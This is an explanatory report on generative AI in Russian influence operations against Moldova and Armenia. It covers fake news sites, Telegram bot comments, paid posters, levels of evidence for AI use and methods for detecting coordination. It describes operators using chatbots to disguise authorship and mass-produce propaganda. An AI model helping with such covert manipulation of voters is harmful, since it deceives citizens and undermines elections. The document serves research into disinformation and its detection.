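# Generative AI in hybrid warfare against states on contested borders: Moldova, Armenia, Georgia, the Baltic states and Taiwan

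## What hybrid warfare is, and what generative AI adds to it

Hybrid warfare combines means short of open war, such as covert propaganda, bribery, cyberattacks, sabotage and energy cut-offs, to put pressure on a state. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, came into use in hybrid warfare around 2023, mostly for propaganda.

Moldova, a former Soviet republic of about two and a half million people between Romania and Ukraine, is a small-scale example of this combination. Transnistria, a strip of land along its Ukrainian border, broke away in the early 1990s and still hosts Russian troops. In autumn 2024 Moldovans voted for a president and on whether to add the goal of joining the European Union to their constitution. *Foreign and domestic* (Buziashvili, 2026) recounts how networks around Ilan Shor, a pro-Kremlin oligarch in exile, passed Russian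 money to tens of thousands of citizens with instructions on how to vote. Meanwhile, pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram repeated that a pro-European win would make Moldova "the next Ukraine". A year later, around the parliamentary election, forged documents and out-of-context videos spread claims that Ukraine was about to invade Transnistria, or that NATO would do so after the vote. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 governments share information about foreign interference, collected these claims. Payments can win votes without persuasion, and fear of war can still affect voters who refuse the money.

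The online part of such a campaign is an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The EU calls operations run from abroad foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Ordinary propaganda, by contrast, is open about its source. Five days before Moldova's 2025 election, for example, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, issued a press release under its own name falsely claiming that the EU and NATO planned to occupy the country. The covert part began when websites posing as Moldovan and Romanian news portals spread the release as if it were local news.

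Laundering is passing a false story through an outlet that looks independent, to hide its origin from readers. Both fake websites and real politicians can do it. Buziashvili describes a pattern in which a foreign actor supplies the first version of a story and domestic actors adapt it for their own purposes, which makes it sound local and lets the foreign actor deny involvement.

### Why these states are exposed

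The most obvious weakness of these states is unsettled territory. Russia occupies two regions of Georgia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Armenia fought Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh for decades and lost it. China claims Taiwan, which governs itself. In each place, a false report of a coming war builds on a real dispute, so it needs less invention than it would in a country without one.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no breakaway regions and belong to both NATO and the EU. But they have Russian-speaking minorities, especially in Estonia and Latvia, who can follow media made in Russia. Moldova has a similar audience in the Gagauz, a Turkic people in the south, many of whom use Russian. A pro-Kremlin Telegram channel for the Gagauz carried the claim, probably fabricated by Russia, that the same people were voting repeatedly at different polling stations in Verona.

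Small countries also have few newsrooms. In the weeks before Moldova's 2025 vote, one operation set up at least 45 fake sites posing as Moldovan or Romanian media. That number would be negligible in the American news market, but it is large compared with the number of real outlets in a country Moldova's size. Votes can also be close. The 2024 referendum passed with just over 50 percent, so a campaign to defeat it needed only to change the votes of a few thousand people or keep them at home.

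### The Russian operations

The names below come mostly from the researchers and companies that track these operations.

Storm-1516 is an influence operation that spreads invented scandals. Its operators publish a story on a site made to look like a local newspaper, or in a video with a supposed whistleblower, and have a network of X accounts promote it. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traces the operation back to at least August 2023 and analysed 77 of its campaigns up to March 2025. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* documents that the accounts spreading its stories include real pro-Russian influencers and fan pages for figures such as Ivanka Trump. Several governments and companies tie Storm-1516 to the Russian state, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

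Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, makes short videos that carry the logos of real news outlets or the names of real institutions and spreads them on X, Bluesky and Telegram. In one from April 2025, a supposed Harvard Business School academic called Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, the world's "most talentless president".

Operation Undercut posts videos on X and TikTok that combine AI-made voiceovers and images with screenshots of mainstream news. The G7 mechanism links it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. After its Moldova network on X went down on September 22, 2025, a new one was running within 24 hours, though few people engaged with either.

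Doppelgänger is named for its copies of real newspapers' websites, which fake accounts promote. It played a minor part in Moldova. A French-language site linked to it ran an article and a video interview about the sentencing of Gagauzia's governor, and each drew roughly 30,000 views.

The Pravda network, which French investigators named Portal Kombat, consists of at least 193 websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. Its Moldovan pages publish hundreds of items a day, including stories from Storm-1516 and Operation Overload, but get almost no genuine engagement.

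The public face of Rybar ("fisherman") is a Telegram channel about the war in Ukraine with some 1.4 million subscribers, whose author, Mikhail Zvinchuk, worked in the Russian defence ministry's press service until 2019, according to Commersant.ge's *OpeanAI has blocked a group of ChatGPT accounts*. Rybar is also linked to outlets that do not declare the connection, including REST Media, and to accounts on X and Telegram that have posted text from the same source.

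### What operators use AI for

The clearest view of this comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or AI company describes accounts it removed and why. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can read what banned users typed and search the web for the output. Its two most relevant reports are *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which includes a group of accounts tied to Rybar, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), on a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) cover a third case, a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark". Several of the examples come from outside the five places this reference covers,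 because the evidence is best there.

| Job | How operators did it before | A case with AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Staff writers, or copying | Long articles on African politics under the byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who appears not to exist | OpenAI |
| Translation | Translators, or crude machine translation | Articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, defending an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina | OpenAI |
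| Comments in bulk | Offices of paid commenters | Comments on a REST Media article about German influence in Moldova, which three Telegram channels posted | OpenAI |
| Synthetic or cloned voices | Voice actors and mimics | Operation Undercut's voiceovers | G7 Rapid Response Mechanism |
| Fake presenters and speakers | Hired actors, doctored clips | An Operation Overload video of Western leaders accusing Moldova's ruling party of fraud | G7 Rapid Response Mechanism |
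| Images | Designers, stolen photographs | Logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland and others | OpenAI |
| Filling websites | Copy and paste | Probably the Pravda network's portals | G7 Rapid Response Mechanism |
| Forging documents | Image-editing software | Fake "leaked" papers in Latin America | Antoniuk |
| Internal reports | Office staff | Dark Clark's reports to an unknown superior | Bot Mutiny |

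Influence operations still use the old methods alongside the new ones. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The face used for "Dr Godsin" also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile, apparently from the 2010s. In Dark Clark, people in Latin America did much of the published research, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians.

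What operators gain from AI is partly disguise. An article on the Burke Institute's site mentions Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and the phrase is a botched rendering of the nickname for Germany's red, yellow and green coalition. No English or German speaker would write it. For the social media posts that promoted the site, the operators used ChatGPT and told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. (Disguise can fail in new ways. One user asked for text without em-dashes, so that it would not look like a chatbot's work, and an article on a Ghanaian site appeared with its dashes stripped out and the sentences garbled.)

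The gain from generating text in the local language is probably larger when the target is a small state. Few foreigners write good Armenian, Georgian or Lithuanian, and an operator once had to find and pay those who did to reach an audience of a few million. A model removes most of that expense, though the actual savings are a guess.

AI does much less to extend a campaign's reach. In the Rybar case, a user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa, that included a network of local agents and large in-person events. The most ambitious of the user's projects had an estimated budget of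 up to $600,000 a year, which suggests the money was meant for people and events rather than chatbot subscriptions.

### How strong the evidence of AI use is

Claims that an operation "used AI" rest on very different footings, and it helps to sort them into three grades.

The strongest evidence is confirmation by the model's maker. OpenAI could confirm the Rybar tweets, for example, because it held the generated text and found exact matches online. But a company can see only how its own models are used. The user behind the Godsin articles also wrote image prompts for Google's Gemini model, and OpenAI could not see what happened in Gemini.

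Technical traces come next. They include a chatbot's reply pasted into an article by mistake, a generator's watermark, and a telltale error. "Svetofor coalition" is a weak trace because it points to machine translation without identifying the program, and an older translation tool could have produced it.

The weakest grade of evidence is a researcher's judgement from the content alone. The G7 mechanism calls it "likely" that the Pravda network and Storm-1516's videos use generative AI. It states without hedging that Undercut's voiceovers are AI-generated but offers no traces, so that claim also belongs in this grade, though at the firmer end. It makes no claim about AI in a supposedly leaked recording of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, which a cloned voice or a good mimic would explain equally well. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian military intelligence paid for the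 AI tools behind Storm-1516's videos, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, which takes this from Bloomberg. That would be strong evidence if the underlying documents were public.

None of these grades shows who ran an operation. Establishing that is called attribution, and it is a separate step from showing that accounts or websites acted together. OpenAI traced the Burke Institute's posts to users very likely in Russia, but a handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and the company could not determine what connected them to the operators.

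### The Breakout Scale

Reports on these campaigns usually count views (how often a platform displayed a post) or engagement (likes, replies and shares), and operators can inflate both. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, cites 274 million views for 34 false Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany. That figure does not show how many of the views came from people, or how many of those people believed the claims.

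The Breakout Scale measures something else, namely how far content gets beyond the accounts that planted it. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, defines six levels that researchers can apply as soon as they find an operation:

- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating to a Chinese campaign against American data centres, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reports.
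- Category Two: it spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform. When OpenAI announced bans on five operations in May 2024, two of them Russian, none scored higher than this, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).
- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the bottom of this level and the Rybar accounts at the top.
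- Category Four: mainstream media pick it up. The Godsin articles got here, at the low end, because African news sites ran them.
- Category Five: a celebrity, a political candidate or someone of similar prominence repeats it. Dark Clark is the first operation OpenAI has disrupted at this level. Storm-1516 fits as well, since JD Vance, the US vice-president, repeated one of its stories, as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports.
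- Category Six: it sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence.

The levels rank campaigns by the kind of breakout they achieve, so one with a smaller audience can be rated higher. The campaign for the alleged cult leader in Argentina had Facebook pages with a few hundred followers, and its posts typically drew single-digit engagement. It was rated Four because regional news outlets appear to have published some of its articles. The Rybar accounts had far more readers but were rated Three. The ratings also don't reflect AI use. Dark Clark's operators, for example, used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

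The scale also assumes that operations aim for a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it therefore misses campaigns built on relationships. The paper cites a case from April 2025 in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found a firm for hire running fake personas that promoted its clients' politics. For example, a persona that spent months befriending forty people in one Moldovan diaspora chat group would stay in Category One even if all forty changed their votes.

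## Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election

On September 28, 2025, Moldovans elected a 101-seat parliament. The governing Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS), which Sandu founded in 2016, was trying to bring the country into the EU by 2030. Its main rival, the Patriotic Bloc, was an alliance of four parties that accused PAS of leading Moldova into war. Polls in September differed on which of the two was ahead. The election was close to a last chance for Russia to stop Moldova from joining the EU, according to *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025), a report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future.

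The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism monitored the campaign from November 2024 to October 2025 and recorded more than 450 covert videos, articles and posts, which it links with high confidence to known Russian operations. This count gives an idea of how active the operators were but doesn't measure how many people they reached. The mechanism divides the period into three phases.

### November 2024 to August 2025: Operation Overload

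Russian operations made 91 percent of the covert content in the first phase, and Operation Overload made more than half. The operators timed their releases to events such as the EU–Moldova summit, the Pride parade and the August verdict against Evghenia Guțul, the governor of Gagauzia, who was sentenced to seven years in prison for using Russian money in her 2023 campaign.

Most of Overload's material needed no AI. Its operators doctored a Vogue cover to claim that Sandu had one of the world's most expensive presidential wardrobes, made a false chart showing her approval rating falling, and pasted graffiti of her under a guillotine onto photographs of streets.

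From July 8, 2025, Recorded Future saw videos in which the government's spokesman, Daniel Vodă, appeared to deny accusations that Overload had itself invented in earlier fake "investigations" of the government. A viewer who saw the denial first would assume that there had been a real scandal. The operators put fake speech over genuine press footage of Vodă, so anyone who finds the original can show that the words are false. Recorded Future judges that the speech came from a voice model and not from a mimic. The G7 mechanism likewise labels two other Overload videos as AI-generated without giving traces: the one of Western leaders accusing PAS of fraud, and a music video mocking Sandu and the slow progress towards the EU. All of this belongs in the weakest grade of evidence, though there are few other ways to explain a dubbed spokesman.

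Overload also targets the journalists and fact-checkers who debunk such videos, tagging them in posts and emailing them. One message about Moldova went to Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, whose name the videos also misuse. Recorded Future puts nearly all the Moldovan material in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. But it counts a debunking article in the mainstream press as a Category Four breakout, so journalists can raise the operation's rating by exposing it.

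In May the operators moved to TikTok, where thirteen new accounts drew nearly 3 million views and 30,000 shares. That is a lot for accounts with no history, and Buziashvili suspects that the operators paid to boost the numbers.

### August to September 2025: Undercut and Storm-1516

In the second phase Operation Undercut made more than half of the recorded content, but Storm-1516 had by far the bigger audience.

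Undercut targeted Moldovans with Romanian-language content about household worries such as inflation, failing farms and the cost of raising children. Recorded Future found four of its TikTok accounts, including "Bella Popescu", supposedly run by a photographer and film editor. The evidence of AI use is stronger than for Overload. Besides the synthetic voiceovers, some videos very likely used "Aisha", "Elena" and "Marcus", stock avatars from the commercial video service VEED, as presenters. This comes close to a technical trace, since anyone can compare the presenters' faces with VEED's avatars.

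The tools did not bring the network a large audience. About 70 parallel accounts on platforms other than TikTok typically drew a little over 100 views a post. Many of these accounts posted in Romanian under Indian or Bangladeshi names, which suggests that the operators had bought or recycled them. The TikTok videos regularly got thousands of views, and one in which "Bella Popescu" called on Sandu to resign passed 113,000. But the G7 mechanism found no significant engagement, and Recorded Future found no spread beyond the network's own accounts.

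Storm-1516 worked with fewer and bigger stories. Alliance4Europe and its partners counted seventeen false stories about Moldova between June 19 and September 23. Five came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a body that the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that overlaps with Storm-1516. The story of a site called EU Files is a good illustration of the method:

1. The operators registered the site on July 31 and put the names of real journalists from the Romanian outlet Digi24 on its articles.
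2. Within six days they published about 200 articles on the same subjects that the BBC and Euronews were covering.
3. On August 4 they added one original piece, about a "leaked dossier" in which PAS sold off Moldova's electricity for a €15 million donation from a Romanian mining company. The company does not exist.
4. Within hours at least 30 X accounts posted a video version with a text-to-speech voice, and linked to the site in a second post.
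5. The site published for one more day and then stopped.

The researchers ran ten of the filler articles through two AI detectors, and both rated all ten as probably machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and ten articles is a small sample. The pace of publication is better evidence, because hardly anyone would pay writers for 200 articles that nobody was meant to read. The researchers suspect that a script rewrote existing news. The one article that mattered looked hand-written to them, so a person probably thought up the lie and AI produced the filler around it.

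It is harder to tell whether the videos used generative AI, because several could have been made with only an actor and a phone. In one from August 18, a woman posing as an election worker speaks Romanian and shows ballots already marked for PAS. Alliance4Europe calls it "likely manipulated or staged". At least 19 accounts spread it, and a single post by an Ivanka Trump fan account drew 2.4 million views. Together, the posts had several million views but only around 10,000 likes and a few hundred reposts, which usually means that someone has inflated the views. The subtitles were in English, so Moldovan voters were probably not the main audience.

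### The election weekend

All the Russian networks were busiest on September 27 and 28. In the weeks before, Storm-1516 had started using its 45 or more fake news sites, part of a group of over 250 aimed at the election. Alliance4Europe examined eight Romanian-language ones, with names such as hotnews24 and noutatirapide ("quick news"). Their operators had registered the domains between July 28 and August 16, given the sites nearly identical structures, and published ordinary news before adding as many as four false stories. The ordinary news probably came from AI rewriting here too, although the researchers ran the detectors only on articles from EU Files.

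Another site copied PAS's campaign website almost exactly, under an address ending in .eu instead of .md. The only real difference was an extra page of invented promises, including conscription for women and higher income tax. The copy was arguably the most deceptive thing the operation built, though copying a website is easy without AI. At least fourteen X accounts spread the false promises, but their posts got several hundred thousand views, far fewer than the staged videos.

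The final videos claimed fraud. One appeared to show ballots for the opposition being thrown away or burned, and its English version had at least five million views on X. Such a story could be useful to Russia without changing any votes, because it gave people abroad a reason to doubt the result if PAS won.

The Pravda network was the most active in repeating the SVR's press release, which claimed that the EU and NATO were planning an occupation. The monitors found at least 33 articles about the release. As before, almost no real users engaged with the network's pages.

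### Bot comments on Telegram

The G7 report does not cover a separate campaign in the comment sections of Moldovan Telegram channels. The research company OpenMinds studied this campaign in a report that Kyiv Post reprinted just before the vote. OpenMinds started with 253 political and news channels, found 88 with open comments, and identified 462 accounts that behaved like bots in 76 of them. Buziashvili's figure of 253 channels is the size of the whole sample. Between July 1 and September 15, these accounts posted 62,229 comments, 12.8 percent of the total. In 16 channels, they wrote more than half of the comments.

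About 95 percent of the comments were unique. Older bot networks paste the same few texts repeatedly, which makes them easy for a filter or an attentive reader to spot. The speed of the comments and the mistakes in them all but rule out paid writers told not to repeat themselves, which uniqueness alone would not. On September 13, one account left 2,815 comments under a single post about Sandu's visit to Italy. Of these, 2,620 were different, but all called Sandu a dictator.

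The bots' mistakes are stronger evidence of machine writing. When a Gagauz channel posted that it was raining in the regional capital, Comrat, bots wrote all thirteen of the comments and blamed President Sandu. One complained that she "even controls the weather to make life worse for the people". A person paid to attack Sandu would probably have skipped the post, but a program that feeds each new post to a language model, with instructions to turn it against the government, would comment anyway. Some comments also appeared inside quotation marks, which happens when a script copies a model's answer without cleaning it. These technical traces, the middle grade of evidence, show machine writing about as well as outside researchers can, but they do not identify the model.

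OpenMinds had two reasons to suspect Russia rather than the local opposition. Of the 462 accounts, 347 also commented in Russian and Ukrainian channels, where they attacked Ukraine's president and repeated Russia's terms for peace talks. Eight appeared in channels from occupied Ukraine, among bots that OpenMinds already knew from earlier work. A Moldovan party would have little reason to comment in those channels.

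The bots were poorly targeted, however, commenting mostly in channels that were already hostile to Sandu and did not moderate their comments. One post with fewer than 400 views got 95 bot comments. Another 118 accounts did nothing but promote an AI-generated video against Sandu. They posted 3,639 comments, but the video had only about 1,400 views by September 16. Odessa Journal's *How Kremlin bots attacked Moldova on election day* gives OpenMinds' later figures: 584 accounts, a record 3,797 comments on election day, and 2,900 views for the video.

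### REST Media

REST Media presented itself as an English-language investigative outlet. Its operators registered the domain on June 20, 2025, through services that hide the owner, and opened X and Telegram accounts four days later. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) connects it to Rybar, partly because several images on the site still carried the path of their source folder, whose name included "Rybar". OpenAI's later bans also suggest a link to Rybar.

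By late September the REST site had nineteen articles on Moldova, which portrayed Western aid as blackmail, media regulation as censorship, and the courts as under PAS's control. It is unclear how much of this AI wrote. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that tracks online influence operations, concluded that AI tools generated all of REST's content, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, but the story does not explain how Reset Tech knew. DFRLab researchers found prompts for sale online that make the image generator Midjourney produce collages very similar to REST's, but wrote that they could not identify the tool REST had used. Confirmed AI use is limited to comments on a REST article. OpenAI matched those comments to a user's prompts.

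In the data DFRLab used, which ran from August to early September, REST's Moldovan coverage appeared in eleven original posts, eight articles and 49 reposts, and drew 3.11 million views. Telegram contributed only 2,340 of these, and almost all the rest came from one TikTok video that other accounts reposted repeatedly. In the video, H.D. Hartmann, whom pro-Kremlin media have quoted as a Romanian analyst, tells viewers in Romanian that Germany is "colonizing" Moldova through Sandu. There is no way to know how many of those viewers went on to the article. On X, four posts by two pro-Kremlin influencers added more than 700,000 views. Reset Tech also found that REST paid "engagement farms" in Africa, businesses that sell likes and reposts, to push its stories from verified accounts.

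### InfoLeaders

InfoLeaders hired Moldovans to run fake accounts. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)* describes how a reporter for the Moldovan investigative paper joined a training programme that started on April 8, 2025, attended every call, did none of the tasks and was still promoted. The BBC also placed someone inside InfoLeaders. Recruits were to be paid 3,000 lei (about $170) a month through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under international sanctions that serves the defence ministry.

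DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) describes how Russian-speaking "curators" organized the recruits' working day. They sent out video tutorials, held an audio call at eight every evening, and assigned each recruit a fixed number of posts or comments. Recruits sent links to their posts to a Telegram bot, which the curators used to calculate pay. Recruits had to reword the text so that the posts would not look coordinated, but copy the hashtags exactly. The curators sometimes planted spelling mistakes in the hashtags to track how far they spread. At New Year, the recruits with the most views could win an iPhone.

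At first the posts supported Ilan Shor's Victory Bloc. When the election commission refused to register several Shor-affiliated parties, the curators switched at least some of the group to supporting another party, Moldova Mare, which they called "the new friend", and told recruits to delete traces of the old one. Some recruits also ran street polls with leading questions, and the accounts posted about polls that showed PAS losing. These polls could have been used to dispute the result later.

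The curators taught recruits to make posts and videos with tools such as ChatGPT, and wanted satire that looked homemade, according to *Russian-funded disinformation network exposed by BBC in Moldova*. This is a witness's evidence, which doesn't quite fit any of the three grades. It is better than a guess from the content because a reporter saw the instructions, but it doesn't show how many of the network's 28,708 posts a chatbot generated. More importantly, unlike the Telegram bots, the people posting this material were real people in Moldova, who could choose songs, jokes and local grievances that an outsider would miss.

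The network was also cheap. By August it had about 200 InfoLeaders, not all of them active, so wages would have cost at most about $34,000 a month.

Other TikTok networks worked alongside it. Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, tracked 100 fake accounts whose posts, mostly against PAS, drew 13.9 million views in a month. Promo-LEX, a Moldovan election monitor, found 500 that posted the same videos under two hashtags to push them into the trending lists. Moldova asked TikTok to remove 443 channels, but TikTok declined most of the requests.

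### Money and organisers

Far more money went to paying people directly than to online influence. *Interfering from Exile*, by Alliance4Europe, cites the authorities' estimate that Shor's organisation sent about $39 million to the bank accounts of thousands of Moldovans before the 2024 votes. Telegram bots told people how to open an account and what to do for the money, such as voting "no" to the EU or joining a protest. These bots were simple menu programs, unlike the AI commenters of 2025. OCCRP counted $15 million of transfers in a scheme to bribe 130,000 voters. Shor called the payments "salaries" for explaining the advantages of the Eurasian economic space. The 2024 referendum passed by roughly 10,500 votes, and 130,000 people would be about 8 percent of those who voted in 2025. On these figures, the 2024 payments would have funded all 200 InfoLeaders for nearly a century.

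Priests were also paid. According to United24 Media's *Russia Allegedly Paid Moldovan Priests to Launch Telegram Campaign Against EU*, Reuters interviewed clerics who had gone on free trips to Moscow in 2024 and come home with Promsvyazbank debit cards, later loaded with about $1,200 each. In return, they were to open Telegram channels for their parishes, where the few readers know the priest, and use them to oppose the government's pro-Western course.

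Shor also had open channels. His network and several allied politicians bought 1,505 advertisements on Meta's platforms between April 30 and July 28, 2025, for an estimated €45,000, according to the Moldovan think tank WatchDog. Moldova24, an online television station for Russian speakers, has broadcast since September 2024. Recorded Future judges that the Russian state broadcaster RT very likely helped set it up and hosts its website.

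By 2025 the police were better prepared. In the week before the vote they made 74 arrests in 250 raids over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. In another raid, on September 18, they seized cash and laptops from suspects. Police said the suspects took instructions over Telegram on how to spread disinformation videos and comment on them, which suggests that the same organisation could both hand out cash and assign posts.

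### Reach and result

Buziashvili adds up the reach of four operations to at least 136.1 million views and 3.79 million interactions, in a country of 2.4 million people. Undercut and the Pravda network are not among the four. The separate figures come from Buziashvili, DFRLab and Alliance4Europe:

| Operation | What the researchers counted | Views | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | 17 stories on 13 fake sites, 39 accounts | About 59 million (about 45 million in a sample of X posts) | No total; low for the views |
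| InfoLeaders | 28,708 posts from 253 accounts | 55.4 million | 2.74 million |
| REST Media | 11 posts, 8 articles, 49 reposts | 3.11 million | 469,000 |
| Operation Overload, TikTok only | Videos from 13 accounts | Nearly 3 million | 30,000 shares |
| All four, as Buziashvili totals them | | At least 136.1 million | 3.79 million |

The rows add up to about 120 million views, so the total must include material missing from the table. The total is 57 views per resident, but many of the viewers were not residents. Storm-1516 wrote largely for English speakers on X. It is doubtful that much can be concluded from any of these counts.

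If the studies counted views and interactions in the same way, InfoLeaders had about 40 percent of the views but over 70 percent of the likes, shares and comments. Storm-1516 had more views than InfoLeaders but at most about 15 percent of the interactions. Some of InfoLeaders' lead is fake, since recruits had orders to like and share each other's posts. Even so, the operation with the most local people got the most interactions, while Undercut and the Telegram bots, which relied most on AI-generated text or presenters, got few or none.

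PAS won. The election commission approved the results on October 5, and OstroV's *The Moldovan elections as a prototype of future elections in Ukraine* (2025) lists them:

| Party | Share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) | 50.20% | 55 |
| Patriotic Bloc | 24.17% | 26 |
| Alternative | 7.96% | 8 |
| Our Party | 6.20% | 12 together with Democracy at Home |
| Democracy at Home | 5.62% | |

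Turnout was 52.24 percent, a little over 1.6 million voters. PAS kept its majority, though a narrower one than in 2021. Two weeks before the vote, OpenMinds had predicted that no big party would win a majority. In their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2025), observers from the OSCE, the European security organisation, called the election competitive but "marred by serious cases of foreign interference", along with illicit financing, cyberattacks and widespread disinformation.

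Fake accounts remained active after the vote. Between January 1 and April 14, 2026, although no national election was near, 259 inauthentic TikTok accounts drew about 115.6 million views, according to StratCom Moldova's *Public Awareness Report on Information Manipulation* (2026). One false story that year was that the government would bring 300,000 migrants into the country.

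## Armenia's 2026 election, and how investigators traced the fake news sites

Armenia elected a parliament on June 7, 2026, about eight months after Moldova, and its voters faced a similar choice. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whose Civil Contract party has governed since 2018, had been moving Armenia away from Russia since the loss of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023. Armenia stopped taking part in the CSTO, a Russian-led military alliance, in 2024. In 2025 it passed a law on joining the EU and initialled a peace agreement with Azerbaijan. Pashinyan's main rival was Strong Armenia, the party of Samvel Karapetyan, a Russian-Armenian billionaire under house arrest on charges that included publicly calling for the seizure of power.

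Much of the Russian pressure was open. According to the OSCE's observers, Russia restricted imports of Armenian flowers, mineral water and alcohol, and in late May announced that it would revise its terms for supplying gas, oil products and diamonds (the EU pledged more than €50 million to reduce the impact). Vladimir Putin warned that Armenia's hopes of joining the EU carried risks like those Ukraine had faced.

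Some methods came directly from Moldova. DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026) describes how Evrazia, a Russian organisation with Ilan Shor on its board of trustees, gave food to people displaced from Nagorno-Karabakh, promoted a petition in defence of the Armenian Church and offered plane tickets to Armenians in Russia who would fly home to vote. Evrazia seems to have achieved less than in Moldova. The petition supposedly gained 224,756 signatures in four weeks, although its website had about 500 visitors a month. Activists also collected signatures at rallies. Reporters from the Armenian outlet CivilNet, posing as voters in Russia, received flight details but no tickets.

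### The 45 campaigns

The largest covert effort came from Storm-1516, an operation that several governments tie to the Russian state. *All operations on Armenia* (Bodnar and N., 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Storm-1516 ran more than 30 campaigns against Armenia between April 2025 and April 2026, more than against any other country. Seven weeks after the vote, DFRLab and CivilNet published an investigation of 45 campaigns from June 2025 to June 2026, each consisting of one false story and the posts that spread it. They collected over 1,650 original posts on X.

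Most of the stories attacked Pashinyan, and a few themes kept returning. He was selling the country to Turkey and Azerbaijan, or he was an enemy of Christianity, or he and his wife were corrupt and depraved. The Gnida Project's *Disinformation update*, by a research initiative that tracks Russian disinformation, gives dates for the campaigns of the last two months:

- Around April 20, four days before Armenians commemorate the genocide of 1915, he had supposedly cancelled the ceremonies and ordered the genocide museum to become a general museum of Armenian history.
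- Around May 10, he had agreed to a Turkish military base with Azerbaijani staff.
- Around May 21, he had hidden an HIV infection since 2010. The "proof" was a set of prison documents, in a video with CivilNet's own logo.
- On May 27, France had sent 800 soldiers of the Foreign Legion to protect him and, if necessary, fly him out.
- On May 28, he had agreed to take up to 250,000 Muslim refugees from the EU in return for candidate status.

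Armenian politicians told similar stories. On May 19 Storm-1516 claimed that the government was building homes for 600,000 Azerbaijanis along the border, while Strong Armenia's leader repeatedly told voters that 300,000 Azerbaijanis would settle in the country. OSCE observers found the leader's claim unsubstantiated. Either may have borrowed from the other, or both may have drawn on a fear that was already common.

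### The accounts that spread them

More than 450 X accounts took part. To find the core of the network, DFRLab linked accounts that had posted in the same campaign and kept only the pairs that had done so at least five times. This left a dense group of accounts, many of which had already spread stories about other countries' elections. The most active, @DangerousThinkg, posted in 26 of the 45 campaigns. Since its creation in May 2023, it had published over 373,000 posts, more than 325 a day, and nearly 94 percent of its posts in 2026 were retweets. Bodnar and N. counted about 1,000 accounts that shared links to the Armenian stories, 36 of them with at least 100,000 followers. Their audiences ranged from followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory to supporters of Iran.

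DFRLab also wanted to know whether these accounts worked from a common text. It compared the wording of posts within each campaign in three steps:

1. Count how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, occurs in a post.
2. Multiply each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. A word in every post gets log 1, which is 0, and drops out. A rare word weighs heavily.
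3. Treat each post's list of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per term, and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Identical posts score 1, and posts with no term in common score 0.

DFRLab treated any score above 0.75 as a sign of a shared template. Six accounts posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns and also stood out on the network map. Two of them, @TFMDMIA and @DangerousThinkg, matched word for word only twice. DFRLab concluded that the accounts coordinated but did not post automatically, which would fit people who receive a text and change it slightly.

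DFRLab names two limits of the score. Google Translate had turned 56 of the 529 messages into English for the comparison, and machine translation tends to replace varied phrasing with the same common words, so some scores may be too high. Accounts that write about the same event also share names and vocabulary, whether or not they know each other. The high threshold makes false matches less likely but doesn't rule them out. The score can also miss coordination when every text is worded differently, as the bots' comments in Moldova were.

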